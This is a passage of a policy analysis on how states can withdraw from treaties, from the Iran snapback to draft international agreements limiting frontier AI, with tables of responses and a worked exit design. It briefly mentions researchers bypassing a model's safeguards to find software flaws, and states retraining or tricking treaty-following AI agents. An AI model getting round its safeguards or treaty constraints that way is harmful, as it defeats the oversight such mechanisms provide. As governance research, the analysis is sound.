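If Iran left the treaty, it would face no further automatic UN penalty. In the simple test of deterrence, C should include only the harm a state would suffer because it left. Iran is already under the UN sanctions and would remain under them whether or not it stayed in the treaty. The E3 used that penalty in response to Iran's breach of the JCPOA, so they can no longer threaten it to deter exit. Iran would still risk another attack, the loss of Russian fuel and a longer wait for sanctions relief.

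### Whether the snapback removed leverage

The sanctions returned in September 2025 without Russian or Chinese support, as American negotiators had wanted to make possible. Support on the Council has also held up. Although five elected members were replaced at the end of 2025, eleven of the fifteen members voted to hold the 2026 meetings and to renew the panel. Some may only have wanted a discussion, so these votes do not prove that all eleven accept the snapback as valid. A smaller group went further in June 2026, when Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined six Western governments in calling on all states to implement the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

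Critics of the snapback can point to Iran's response. Davenport reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian called the return of the sanctions "unfair, unjust, and illegal". Within weeks, Iran abandoned the Cairo understanding on inspections. The E3 had carried out their largest threat and had no comparable one left.

The E3 would have lost the threat of snapback on 18 October 2025 even if they had not used it. The fairer comparison is with the extension that Russia and China proposed, which would have kept the snapback available until 18 April 2026. The war began seven weeks before then. An extension might have allowed more time for inspections and talks, but the E3's threat probably would not have restrained Israel or the United States, since neither needed a UN resolution to attack.

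There is also little sign that the sanctions by themselves pushed Iran out of the NPT. Iranian officials had warned that the return of sanctions could lead to withdrawal, yet fourteen months later Iran was still a party. Rezaei tied an exit to renewed fighting, not to the UN measures. The snapback probably weakened the deterrent to leaving, since one penalty had already been imposed, while the war gave Iran a stronger reason to leave.

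The restored sanctions could still serve as a bargaining chip, because the Council can lift them in exchange for Iranian concessions. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad that provided for diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision and for negotiating a final agreement within 60 days. France told the Council in July that lifting the UN sanctions could be considered only once such an agreement had been carried out, according to the transcript in the UN's *Non-proliferation*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States can each enforce this condition by vetoing an earlier repeal. But Iran says that the UN sanctions never returned, and its largest oil customer agrees, so Iran has little reason to give up uranium to have them removed unless the American and European sanctions are lifted too.

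## What draft AI agreements say should follow an exit

Efforts to negotiate an international limit on AI development were still at a very early stage in 2026 (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). So far, most proposed rules for leaving such an agreement have come from researchers.

Governments have written one AI treaty, but it has a different purpose. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew up a convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), including Canada, Israel and Japan (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three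 Council of Europe members, have ratified it (encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

The convention does not limit how powerful an AI system may be, and it does not cover national defence. A party can leave at any time by notifying the organisation's secretary-general, and the withdrawal takes effect about three months later, without penalty. Leaving a human rights treaty does little direct harm to the other parties, but leaving an agreement that limits AI development could endanger all of them, if the people who propose such limits are right about the risk.

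### The limits a state would be leaving

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with notes on precedents. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and inspections.

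The draft measures a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Developers have already passed the upper limit many times. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

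Owners would also have to keep AI chips in a monitored facility if the group had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, whereas a data centre with 10,000 of them would need about 56 hours. A state that still had one such data centre when it left the agreement could therefore exceed the old limit within days. It could also resume the research that the agreement forbids. Such research has historically cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year.

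Scher and colleagues considered whether an agreement should instead get rid of existing chips and chip factories. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the hardware to let people continue using today's AI models, so their agreement depends heavily on what happens to the chips when a state leaves.

### A year's notice and a duty to disarm

Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw on nearly the same grounds as the NPT, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. The withdrawing state notifies the technical body rather than the Security Council, and does not have to submit a statement of the events.

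During those twelve months, the departing state must help the coalition certify that, after leaving, it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must either move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control that the Executive Council has approved, or make them permanently unusable.

These duties go much further than a nuclear supplier's right of return, because they cover chips and machines that the state designed and built itself as well as those it imported. Unlike a party to the NPT, a party to this agreement would have accepted such a duty when it joined. A withdrawing state would also lose uses of AI that the agreement allows. Members can run existing models in monitored data centres, but a state that completed the withdrawal procedure would have no large data centres left. Scher and colleagues did not readily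 find precedents for such duties in earlier withdrawal clauses.

The clause does not make certification a condition of leaving. If a state kept its chips and turned the inspectors away, it would be in breach for the rest of the year and then out of the agreement. Lawyers could argue about whether a state that breaks its promises while withdrawing has left at all, as they did over North Korea's short notice. Finke notes that under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a party in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, even if it has given notice. An AI agreement could likewise keep a state bound until the technical body had certified the removal of its chips.

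On the draft's wording, the United States or China could also block challenge inspections of its own sites for a year after announcing its withdrawal. These inspections are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, and the Executive Council must agree to them by consensus. Each country would still be a party during that year and could withhold its agreement as a council member.

### Protective actions

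After an exit, the draft relies on what it calls protective actions. Article XII allows a party to sabotage another state's AI development with cyber operations, seize its chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The action must be necessary, proportionate and based on credible evidence that the target is trying to build ASI or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the party should first try other steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

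Under Article XV, a state remains exposed to these actions after it withdraws. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea under Resolution 1718 as a precedent, although the Security Council imposed those by an ordinary vote.

A single government could act under Article XII on its own assessment of the evidence, much as one participant could invoke the Iran snapback. But the snapback needed no further decision once validly invoked, while nothing happens under Article XII unless a government decides to act.

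The parties also promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression or retaliate against it. A state that has left is one of the most likely targets of such action, but it could argue that the promise no longer binds it. Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments would dispute that training an AI model is an armed attack or justifies striking first.

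They put the threat in writing because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think clear rules make deterrence more effective and harder to abuse. Other arms control treaties usually leave the possibility of force unstated.

### Cutting off chips

MIRI's researchers developed these terms from an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a global halt. The draft calls itself illustrative and says its writers are not well versed in international law. Its withdrawal article is almost identical to the later one, but its institutions differ. A new agency would carry out the treaty under a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The council would approve challenge inspections by majority, so a departing great power could not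 block them alone.

The earlier draft also spells out what a state loses by being outside the treaty. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. The agency would apply a presumption of approval to AI chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial to sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Exports of other advanced computer chips to non-parties would also need the agency's authorisation.

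These rules would apply to a departing state from the day its withdrawal took effect, because it would then be a non-party. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, nobody would have to prove a violation or vote on a penalty. The agency could make exceptions, but only if someone persuaded it to.

The draft's treatment of the notice period is less well designed. A state that had given notice would remain a party for twelve months, and AI chip sales to it would still be presumed approved. In 2005 the United States proposed that nuclear suppliers treat a notice of withdrawal as sufficient reason to suspend deliveries, but the AI draft has no equivalent for chips. It is stricter about chipmaking equipment. Before approving a transfer, even between parties, the agency must assess the risk that the recipient will leave the treaty. A government that had given notice would presumably fail that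 test, and one that had only threatened to leave might fail it too.

A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would use trade in a similar way. An international organisation would certify only states that met agreed AI standards and restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, think this could be a powerful incentive to join if the leading AI states took part. The restrictions could also penalise exit, since a state that gave up its certification would face them too. But the organisation would first have to withdraw the certificate, unless the rules made it lapse on exit.

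### Four months' notice and an end date

Finke considers withdrawal from the point of view of a state that might need to leave. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, that some weaker AI powers have stayed out, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. A state's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation.

In Finke's central scenario, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

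The MIRI draft's twelve-month notice period gives the remaining states time to make sure that the departing state is harmless. Finke's four-month period is meant to release the departing state quickly so that it can compete with an outsider. He estimates that American models are only about seven months ahead of China's, so a twelve-month wait would be hard for the United States to accept in that situation. But four months would leave the other members little time to inspect and remove a great power's chips, and Finke does not propose that they try.

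Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships and could not be ended by any party for about fourteen years. Even without a clause, a state might claim a right to leave under the Vienna Convention because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely case of such a change is a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

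His agreement would also have an end date. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. On this wording, an extension needs agreement, so the limits would lapse if the parties agreed on nothing. A state that wanted to escape the limits could wait for the fifth year and withhold its consent, avoiding both the notice period and the embarrassment of being the one to leave. A possible remedy, which Finke mentions, is to let a chosen subset of the parties decide on the next phase.

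The MIRI draft has no end date, and its limits continue unless the Executive Council agrees by consensus to amend them.

Finke does not address what the other parties should do if they consider a withdrawal illegitimate. Governments failed to settle that question in North Korea's case, and a clause based on "extraordinary events" would probably raise it again.

### Proposals without an exit clause

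Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless it is found to be too dangerous. Public bodies called AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states should ensure that its development paused.

A technical finding triggers this response, without a vote among governments. But each state would enforce the pause on its own developers, and the recommendations contain no terms for withdrawal. A government that did not want to pause a valuable model could try to leave the treaty, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. The Vienna Convention's default rules for treaties without an exit clause would make leaving slow and perhaps unlawful, but if the government did leave, it would face no penalty under the treaty.

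*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical and regulatory machinery for a "pause button" on AI training, but does not include a draft treaty. One mechanism is the offline licence, which lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until it receives a new one, even if it has no internet connection. A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences, and could refuse to renew one if the chip had been moved to a prohibited country.

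A treaty body could respond to a state's exit by no longer renewing its offline licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss revoking licences in response to violations, and cite North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as an example of how hard enforcement can be. They also describe chips that shut down when a training run reaches a compute limit. This limit would apply to members and non-members alike, so a state that left the agreement would still be subject to it as long as the hardware worked.

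The MIRI draft does not require devices of this kind for exit, but its notes offer three options to governments that want stronger barriers:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- New chips could need continuing approval from several countries, which could stop granting it to a state that withdrew.
- Governments could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left.

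### Which clauses are automatic

Most of the proposed consequences of exit still depend on a later decision.

| Proposal | Notice period | Duties during notice | Consequences after exit | Who decides | What is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Help with certification; remove or disable chips | Export controls; possible protective actions | Technical body and Executive Council; any party for protective actions | The duty to remove chips |
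| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 12 months | The same | Presumption of denial for chips and equipment; possible protective actions | New agency and its council; any party for protective actions | The duty to remove chips; the loss of normal supply |
| Finke | 4 months | None proposed | None proposed | The departing state | The limits lapse after five years without a new agreement |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed | AI safety institutes, on pauses | The duty to pause, for members only |
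| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No treaty text | No treaty text | Chip licences could go unrenewed | Licensing authority | Chips stop when their licences run out |

The duty to remove chips takes legal effect as soon as a state gives notice. But the departing state has to carry it out, and may have less reason to do so than any other government. The export rule is more likely to be carried out, because that would be up to the remaining members, who want the departing state to be weaker. It would stop new supplies but leave the state with the chips it already has.

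Protective actions are not automatic in either sense. Article XII says that a party "may" take them, and the clause on violations says that the council's measures "may include" sanctions or the surrender of hardware. The agreement would give governments permission in advance, which might spare them a legal argument, but they would still have to make the political decision whether to act.

Among the technical options, the approval system is the closest to an automatic response. If other countries do nothing, the approvals run out and the chips stop working. By contrast, somebody has to press a shutdown switch, and a third country hosting infrastructure has to seize it or let others do so. The approval system would lose this advantage if renewals were routine and officials had to decide to stop them.

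Neither MIRI draft applies a reversed vote to exit, although the earlier one uses similar defaults for other purposes. Under that draft, a request for a medium-sized training run counts as approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days, and an emergency change to the compute limits lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A similar default could have made sanctions begin on the day a withdrawal took effect unless the council voted to stop them.

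### Would a great power sign?

A great power may refuse to join an agreement it cannot safely leave. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to dismantle its AI industry before leaving and would then face a standing threat of attack. In 1946 the Soviet Union opposed an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have taken away the veto over punishing violators. American and Chinese leaders would have similar reasons to avoid giving other states such power over a technology they consider vital to their economies and armed forces.

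Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. Their terms assume that leaders have become convinced that ASI would threaten their own countries no matter who built it. Such leaders would gain little from being free to build it. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. The agreement could also develop in stages, starting with joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs, then tests of verification, and finally binding limits.

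This reply is more convincing about joining than about leaving. Governments use exit clauses when they change their minds, or when a new government takes office that never shared the old one's view. The United States left the Iran deal under a president who had opposed it from the start. A future president or Chinese leader might conclude that the danger has passed, or that the other side is cheating, and would then see the duty to give up chips as a threat to national security.

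Strict terms could also encourage secret violations. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. A government that expects to lose its data centres if it gives notice may prefer to stay in and cheat, and the others would then get no warning. But an easy exit makes it more likely that one state will leave to race towards superintelligence and others will follow, which is what Scher and colleagues worry about.

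A great power might still accept a harsh exit clause because it would bind its rival equally, but there is little evidence of this in nuclear arms control, where the stakes were also very high. The 1991 START treaty let the United States or the Soviet Union leave on six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required only three. Neither treaty required a departing state to give up any weapons.

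## Which automatic responses could work for AI

A state that kept its chips when it left an AI agreement could far exceed the MIRI draft's training limit before a response on the 30-day Iranian timetable took effect. Suppose the state has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they would perform about 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the limit. The state would pass the limit in about seven hours.

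| Chips the state keeps | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations (the limit) | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

If an AI agreement started a thirty-day countdown like the Iran snapback's on the day of exit, a state with 100,000 chips could finish the larger training run before the automatic response took effect. The response would come soon enough only if the state had fewer than about 1,000 chips. The countdown therefore has to run during the notice period, while inspectors are still in the data centres. A ban on new supplies would not stop the run, because the state would use chips it already had.

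A state that passes the limit is not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to build superintelligence. A large training run also needs data, tested code and experienced staff, although a government planning to leave the treaty could prepare some of these in advance.

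The time available is also shrinking. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a result that takes these chips 29 days now will take them about ten days next year and three the year after. A thirty-day delay would also use up a seventh of the lead that Finke estimated American models had over China's.

A state may not need a new training run. The American company Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its model Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A government with a copy of such a model could use it for cyberattacks on the day it left the treaty, and a limit on training would not cover that use.

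These times are the standard for judging the six responses below.

| Response | Trigger | Who carries it out | How soon it has an effect | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued inspections | Notice of withdrawal, or exclusion of inspectors | Inspectors, if the state admits them | At once | Secret sites |
| End of chip and tool sales and servicing | Notice of withdrawal | Supplier governments and companies | Months to years | Chips already in the country |
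| Recall of supplied chips | Notice of withdrawal | The departing state | Weeks to months | Domestic chips, copied models, knowledge |
| Loss of cloud and model access | Notice, or exclusion of inspectors | Cloud and AI companies | Hours | The state's own data centres and copies |
| Release of the other parties | Exit takes effect | Each remaining state | At once in law | The departing state's programme |
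| Restored sanctions | Notice, or refusal to give up chips | Governments, banks and customs officers | Months to years | Chips, models and unwilling trading partners |

### Inspections that continue after exit

Inspectors could respond fastest because they would already be on site. The MIRI draft provides for continuous checks on declared chip clusters, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. For these checks to continue after a state left the treaty, the state would have to accept them when it joined, in a separate agreement like the dormant ones Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear sites.

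The departing state can still bar outsiders from its data centres. Other governments would then know within hours that something was wrong, but they might not know what. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Outsiders can often tell from heat and power use whether a large site is running, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

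The draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. If this duty survived a notice of withdrawal and applied whenever inspectors lost access, other governments would need to establish only that the data centre was drawing power, not what it was computing.

Inspections work poorly against hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. One such cluster is less of a worry, since 100 chips would need more than nine months to reach the limit, but several clusters working together would need less time.

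### An end to sales and servicing

The few suppliers of AI chips and their key inputs can carry out a sales ban without the departing state's help. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the specialised memory that AI chips use.

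The ban would work slowly because AI chips typically take a few years to wear out. If a quarter of the 100,000 chips wore out in the first year and the state could not replace them, the larger run would take 39 days instead of 29. During that year, the state could have completed the run many times. The ban would mainly prevent it from building a larger cluster for a later, more ambitious run.

Chipmaking tools matter more in the long run, because one factory can produce chips for many years. Scher and colleagues were especially worried that a country might join, build up a chip industry with foreign tools and then leave. If servicing ended, output at existing factories would probably start to fall within months, because the most advanced machines need spare parts, software and specialist engineers from their makers. But a government that expected the ban could stockpile parts, and China's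 domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips.

Drafters can also include measures that apply before any state leaves. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council cap total chip production each year, to prevent a state from stockpiling chips that would help it reach superintelligence sooner after withdrawing.

### Recall of supplied chips

Chips are much easier to take back than reactors because they are not radioactive, and workers can unplug them and fly them out. The MIRI draft's reporting rules could also let a supplier know exactly which chips it was owed. Each party would give the technical body a register of its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance.

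The departing state would still have to hand the chips over. It might do so more readily if it were paid for them, and the nuclear agreement between the United States and India provides for such payment. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion. A supplier could also lease the chips from the start, making their return an ordinary term of the contract. Or it could keep them in a third country and rent out their use, which would let it switch them off without the departing state's cooperation.

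No supplier can recall a trained model in the same way, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them. The developer may get one copy back and never learn of the others. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Engineers also keep what they have learned. A recall reduces what the state can train next but doesn't remove the models it has already stored.

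### Loss of cloud and model access

An American case from 2026 shows how quickly a government can cut off a model that runs on a company's own servers. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing American practice as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The framework behind it was still unpublished, and Conner listed as an open question whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only.

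The government had used the system most forcefully in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company on 12 June that export controls now applied to both models. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

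The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told The Irish Times that it had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

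The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested the same tasks on eight weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised the government expanded early access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

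An AI agreement could use this method against a departing state, because a few companies can carry it out within hours without involving that state's officials. But the June order was discretionary rather than automatic, since one government issued it without a published test and withdrew it 18 days later. A Lawfare commentary written while the order was in force argued that Congress should set standards and a process if Washington was going to switch models on and off. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global governance.

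The cut-off was also far too broad. CEPA, a transatlantic policy research group, concluded that it hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A treaty that relied on such cut-offs would need companies to have verified their customers' locations before a crisis, so they could exclude one state and keep serving the rest.

Substitutes would weaken even a precise cut-off. Cody (2026) argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the US export control was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Barrett's market-share condition for the Montreal Protocol is harder to meet for AI, because a single published model of similar ability can serve any number of users. The departing state may also have saved its own copies of models.

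The MIRI draft would not automatically stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries, because inspectors would monitor those chips anyway, though its notes mention a ban as an option. There is a case for letting a departing state keep renting chips while it cooperates. Its work on monitored chips abroad is easier to check than work in its own data centres, and it could lose this access by shutting inspectors out.

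### Sanctions and release from the limits

Most countries joining an AI agreement would have no lifted sanctions to snap back, but many face export controls. Scher and colleagues note that American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment have covered dozens of countries. If suppliers relaxed these controls for states that joined, the controls could return automatically when a state gave notice of withdrawal. This would be a true snapback, and the suppliers would mostly carry it out themselves.

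Broader sanctions on banks, oil or shipping would make leaving more expensive but would not interrupt a training run. They would also depend on many more governments, and the sanctions on Iran returned in law without a working UN committee to oversee them. They are mainly useful as a threat during the notice period, when the departing state can still reverse its decision.

Releasing the other parties from their limits needs the least work, because each state just stops observing them. But this does not restrain the state that left, and governments do not always want to be released. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Those statements were hard to check because inspections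 had stopped. This was a suspension rather than a full exit, but it shows that two rivals may prefer a limit without inspections to no limit at all.

### Responses that machines carry out

Customs officers and companies can delay or refuse to carry out a response. Some proposals would avoid this by building the response into the technology.

The simpler example is the offline chip licence, which runs out after a fixed number of operations. The licensing body could refuse to renew it without sending anyone into the departing country.

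The licences would have to be very short. To keep a cluster of 100,000 chips below 10²⁴ operations, each chip's licence could cover no more than 10¹⁹, which the chip would use up in about seven hours. The licensing body would have to renew every licence three or four times a day. Thirty-day licences would be more convenient but would let the state finish the 10²⁶ run. With short licences, however, a fault at the licensing body could shut down a law-abiding country's data centres within hours.

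The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure controls on chips, with less secure versions possible in months. That estimate assumes a state that may tamper with its chips but fears being caught. A state that has openly left the agreement has less reason to hide its tampering, and could assign its best engineers to defeat the controls.

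A government that controlled the licences could threaten to stop another country's chips in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory. Sharing control among several governments, say five, would make this harder. If all five had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips. If one approval were enough, an ally of the departing state could keep them running. Requiring three approvals avoids both problems, but three allied governments could still use the system to coerce others.

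*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that carry out their users' instructions unless an action would violate a designated treaty. A ministry's agent might refuse to set up a forbidden training run or to arrange a chip shipment to a state under a supply ban. The paper calls this a self-executing commitment. It could reduce the need for inspectors to watch everything a government does with its agents. That scrutiny is one reason states might resist monitoring.

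Such agents are better suited to keeping members compliant than to responding to an exit. The remaining states' agents could continue to apply the supply ban even if an official wanted to ignore it. But the departing state controls its own agents, and could retrain them, replace them with unrestricted ones, or try to trick them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the filter it added in June also blocked harmless requests more often. A treaty-following agent could likewise allow violations or block permitted activity, and it would have to interpret a treaty whose parties might disagree about whether a state had left.

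### If the strongest state leaves

The states with the most to gain from leaving are probably the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries. They also control much of the supply that these responses would cut off. A ban on Nvidia chips would have little effect if the United States left, and the June order shows that the US government can decide for itself who uses American models.

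The United States depends on TSMC's most advanced chips, which are made largely in Taiwan, and on ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so a supply ban could in theory hurt even the leading AI power. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and its government seems very unlikely to carry out such a ban. China depends less on foreign suppliers than it used to, because American export controls have given it a reason to develop its own. Either country would also have enough chips to pass the training limit within hours.

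For the United States and China, the better safeguards are ones they accept while still members, such as allowing inspectors in each other's data centres or keeping important clusters in third countries. Automatic cuts to the supply of chips and tools remain useful against everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Automatic supply cuts could lengthen that delay considerably, because most of those competitors would need foreign chips or tools.

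### If the trigger is false or disputed

A response that takes effect within hours leaves little time to discover a mistake. A cut-off based on a misread satellite image could look like the start of an attack, especially if the treaty also permits sabotage or military strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which countries restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high, and think it would be stable only if governments could see into and disrupt each other's projects.

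In the June order, the government acted on a report that Anthropic considered minor, and the two sides took more than two weeks to resolve the matter even though they were in the same country and had worked together for years. Two rival governments would probably take longer to resolve a dispute over a trigger.

Drafters can reduce this risk by choosing triggers that are public acts, such as a written notice of withdrawal or the exclusion of inspectors. Neither requires anyone to judge what a model can do or what a government intends. The first responses should also be easy to reverse, such as delaying a shipment. Any use of force should remain a separate decision, because nobody can undo an air strike.

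Waiting for certainty could give a violator time to exceed the limit on computing. The MIRI draft would give an accused state five days to explain itself, and in that time 100,000 chips could perform about 17 times the permitted number of operations. The accused state should therefore switch off the disputed chips while others investigate. If the accusation proves false, the state loses a few days of computing and can receive compensation.

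### If release restarts the race

If one state's exit released every other party from its obligations, a single government could end the whole agreement. Each remaining state would know its rivals were also free to train, and would have reason to start before they did. For people who fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, this response would cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

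The threat of automatic release could keep states in the treaty, because a government gains less from leaving if it expects immediate competition than if it expects to race alone. In the simple test of deterrence, release lowers G, the gain from exit. The remaining states may also refuse to stay bound while a rival overtakes them, which is why Finke recommended only four months' notice.

The right response depends on which state leaves. If a small state with 1,000 chips withdraws, the others can stay within their limits at little risk. If the United States or China withdraws, the other will probably not remain bound for long, whatever the treaty provides. A rule that automatically lifted the limits after any exit would treat both cases alike. It would be better to keep the limits in force and let the remaining parties relax them by an ordinary vote once inspectors or intelligence services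 had found evidence of a training run above the limit. This would deter exit less, but a minor power's exit could not then start a general race.

### A worked design

The following design assumes the MIRI draft's training limit, chip register and twelve-month notice period. Its two triggers are a written notice of withdrawal and the exclusion of inspectors from a declared data centre for 24 hours. Suspected secret training would go through an ordinary dispute procedure.

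| Time after the trigger | Step | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Sales of AI chips, chipmaking tools and parts stop, as does servicing | Supplier governments and companies |
| Within 24 hours | The state switches off every large cluster that inspectors cannot watch | The departing state; inspectors and satellites check |
| Day 7 | Access to foreign AI models and rented chips ends if inspectors are still shut out | Cloud and AI companies |
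| Days 30–180 | All large clusters leave the country or go out of service permanently, the largest first | The departing state, under inspection |
| Day 180 | Sanctions begin if any large cluster remains, unless two-thirds of the other parties vote to stop them | Governments, banks and customs officers |
| Day 365 | A notified exit takes effect; inspections and the supply ban continue | Inspectors and suppliers |

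If the state revoked its notice and readmitted the inspectors, the steps would stop and suppliers would resume deliveries. If the state shut inspectors out without giving notice, it would remain a party and the first five steps would still apply. A fund financed by all members would buy the surrendered chips at market value, so the state would have a financial reason to cooperate.

A standing panel of technical experts would have five days to confirm, by majority vote, that the trigger had occurred. It would rule only on that question of fact. The first two steps would remain in force during the review, and the fund would compensate the state if the panel found a mistake. States would appoint the experts in advance, and reserves would fill any vacancy automatically, so no government could stop the process by refusing to agree on a name, as governments did at the World Trade Organization and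 on the UN's Iran committee.

The sanctions would end after two years unless a majority of the other parties renewed them, which addresses Caron's objection to penalties that one state can prolong forever. The other parties would still have to keep to their own limits and could relax them only by the vote described above.

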